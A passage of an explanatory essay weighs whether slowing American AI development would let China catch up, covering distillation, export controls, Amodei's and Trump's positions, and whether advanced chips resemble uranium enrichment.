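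A slowdown of one or two years would be much riskier. Even at a ratio of 12x, the formula gives a lead of only 11 months with shared methods, so China could overtake the United States if it kept its present pace. ChinaTalk argues that China would slow down too, because Chinese companies rely on following American ones. If American companies released each finished model six months later, Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to copy it, and the true gap might not shrink at all. Limiting the compute that American companies can use would reduce the lead more, but probably wouldn't eliminate it.

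This reasoning is convincing for distillation, which requires access to a model. It is weaker for methods that Chinese companies invent themselves or learn from departing employees. Their own research would matter more the longer the pause lasted.

According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow AI development. President Trump opposes any slowdown and says that "whoever wins AI wins". If the government keeps the export controls but rejects a slowdown, the controls will lengthen the lead without producing the safety benefit that Amodei wants from it.

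Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances should matter less. Hacking is the best answer for Amodei's side. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, so a few months of exclusive access could help attackers or defenders considerably. But a country with a better model would still have to build its drones and missiles, and China is a formidable manufacturer.

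Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei compared such sales with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Uranium enrichment plants are a closer parallel to advanced chips than weapons are, because both serve civilian and military customers and it matters how much capacity a country has. The parallel is limited because engineers know roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, while nobody knows how much compute, or how many months of lead, would give one country a decisive advantage over another.
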